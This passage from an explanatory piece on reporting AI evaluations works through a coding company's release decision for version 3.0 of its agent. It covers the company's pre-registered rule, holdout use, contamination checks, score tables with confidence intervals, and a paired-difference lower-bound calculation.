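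The review covers only three reports from spring 2025, all published before STREAM, and its authors helped write that standard. They chose companies that already reported more than most, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time. The omissions are therefore evidence of what careful companies left out in 2025, and may not describe their current reports.

A full report would also give engineers more than yes-or-no answers, which are all they should get from a holdout that is reused. While the set is in use, the company can give the full report to an outside auditor and publish only the decision, then publish the rest when it retires the set.

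### A completed report

The coding company from the earlier examples now wants to replace version 2.4 of its agent with version 3.0. It has written 1,000 new cases and plans to use the holdout at most three times, getting a yes-or-no answer each time. Depending on the answers, it could run any of seven tests: one at first, two after the first answer and four after the second. The company divides its 5% error allowance equally among the seven, so each bound has to hold with 99.3% confidence.

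| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule, published 1 July | Release if the lower bound on the gain over version 2.4 is above zero and the lower bound on the change for easy cases is above −4 points |
| Split, made 24 June | Each case comes from a different program; testers sorted cases by difficulty and assigned them at random within each stratum, before work on version 3.0 began |
| Easy, medium and hard cases | Development: 160, 160, 80. Public: 40, 40, 20. Holdout: 200, 200, 100 |
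| Uses of the holdout | 14 August: version 2.9, rejected. 18 September: version 3.0, accepted |
| Who saw the results | Two testers and an outside auditor saw individual results; everyone else learned only the decisions |
| Candidates tried | 63 on the development set, two of them also on the holdout |
| Failed runs | Nine of 1,000 holdout runs crashed; testers reran them once, as planned, and counted the two that crashed again as failures, one for each version |
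| Contamination checks | The company wrote the cases after the training cutoff of the model that both versions use; a search of the agent's instructions and examples found no holdout text |
| Defects | One script rejected correct fixes from both versions; correcting it would add one success to each and leave the gain unchanged |
| Changes since the last gate | New cases, and a time limit of 30 minutes instead of 20, so scores are not comparable with earlier reports |

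The scores below are from before the correction, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals don't allow for the engineers' tuning on the development set.

| Set | Version 2.4 | Version 3.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, 400 cases | 62.0% (57.2–66.6) | 77.0% (72.6–80.9) | 15.0 points |
| Public, 100 cases | 60.0% (50.2–69.1) | 66.0% (56.3–74.5) | 6.0 points |
| Holdout, 500 cases | 61.0% (56.7–65.2) | 65.4% (61.1–69.4) | 4.4 points (1.2–7.6) |

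A reader can check the decision from the paired results. Version 3.0 alone solved 44 holdout cases, and version 2.4 alone solved 22. The gain has a standard error of about 1.6 points and a lower bound of 0.4 points at 99.3% confidence. On the easy cases, version 3.0 alone solved seven and version 2.4 alone solved five, a gain of 1 point with a lower bound of −3.2. Both conditions hold, though the first only narrowly. The company can therefore claim that version 3.0 is better, but not that it is better by 4 points.

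The company retires the holdout on the day it publishes these figures, and so gives up the third use. It also releases the 500 cases and the random number used to compute their published hash, so that outsiders can check the cases and look for defects the testers missed.
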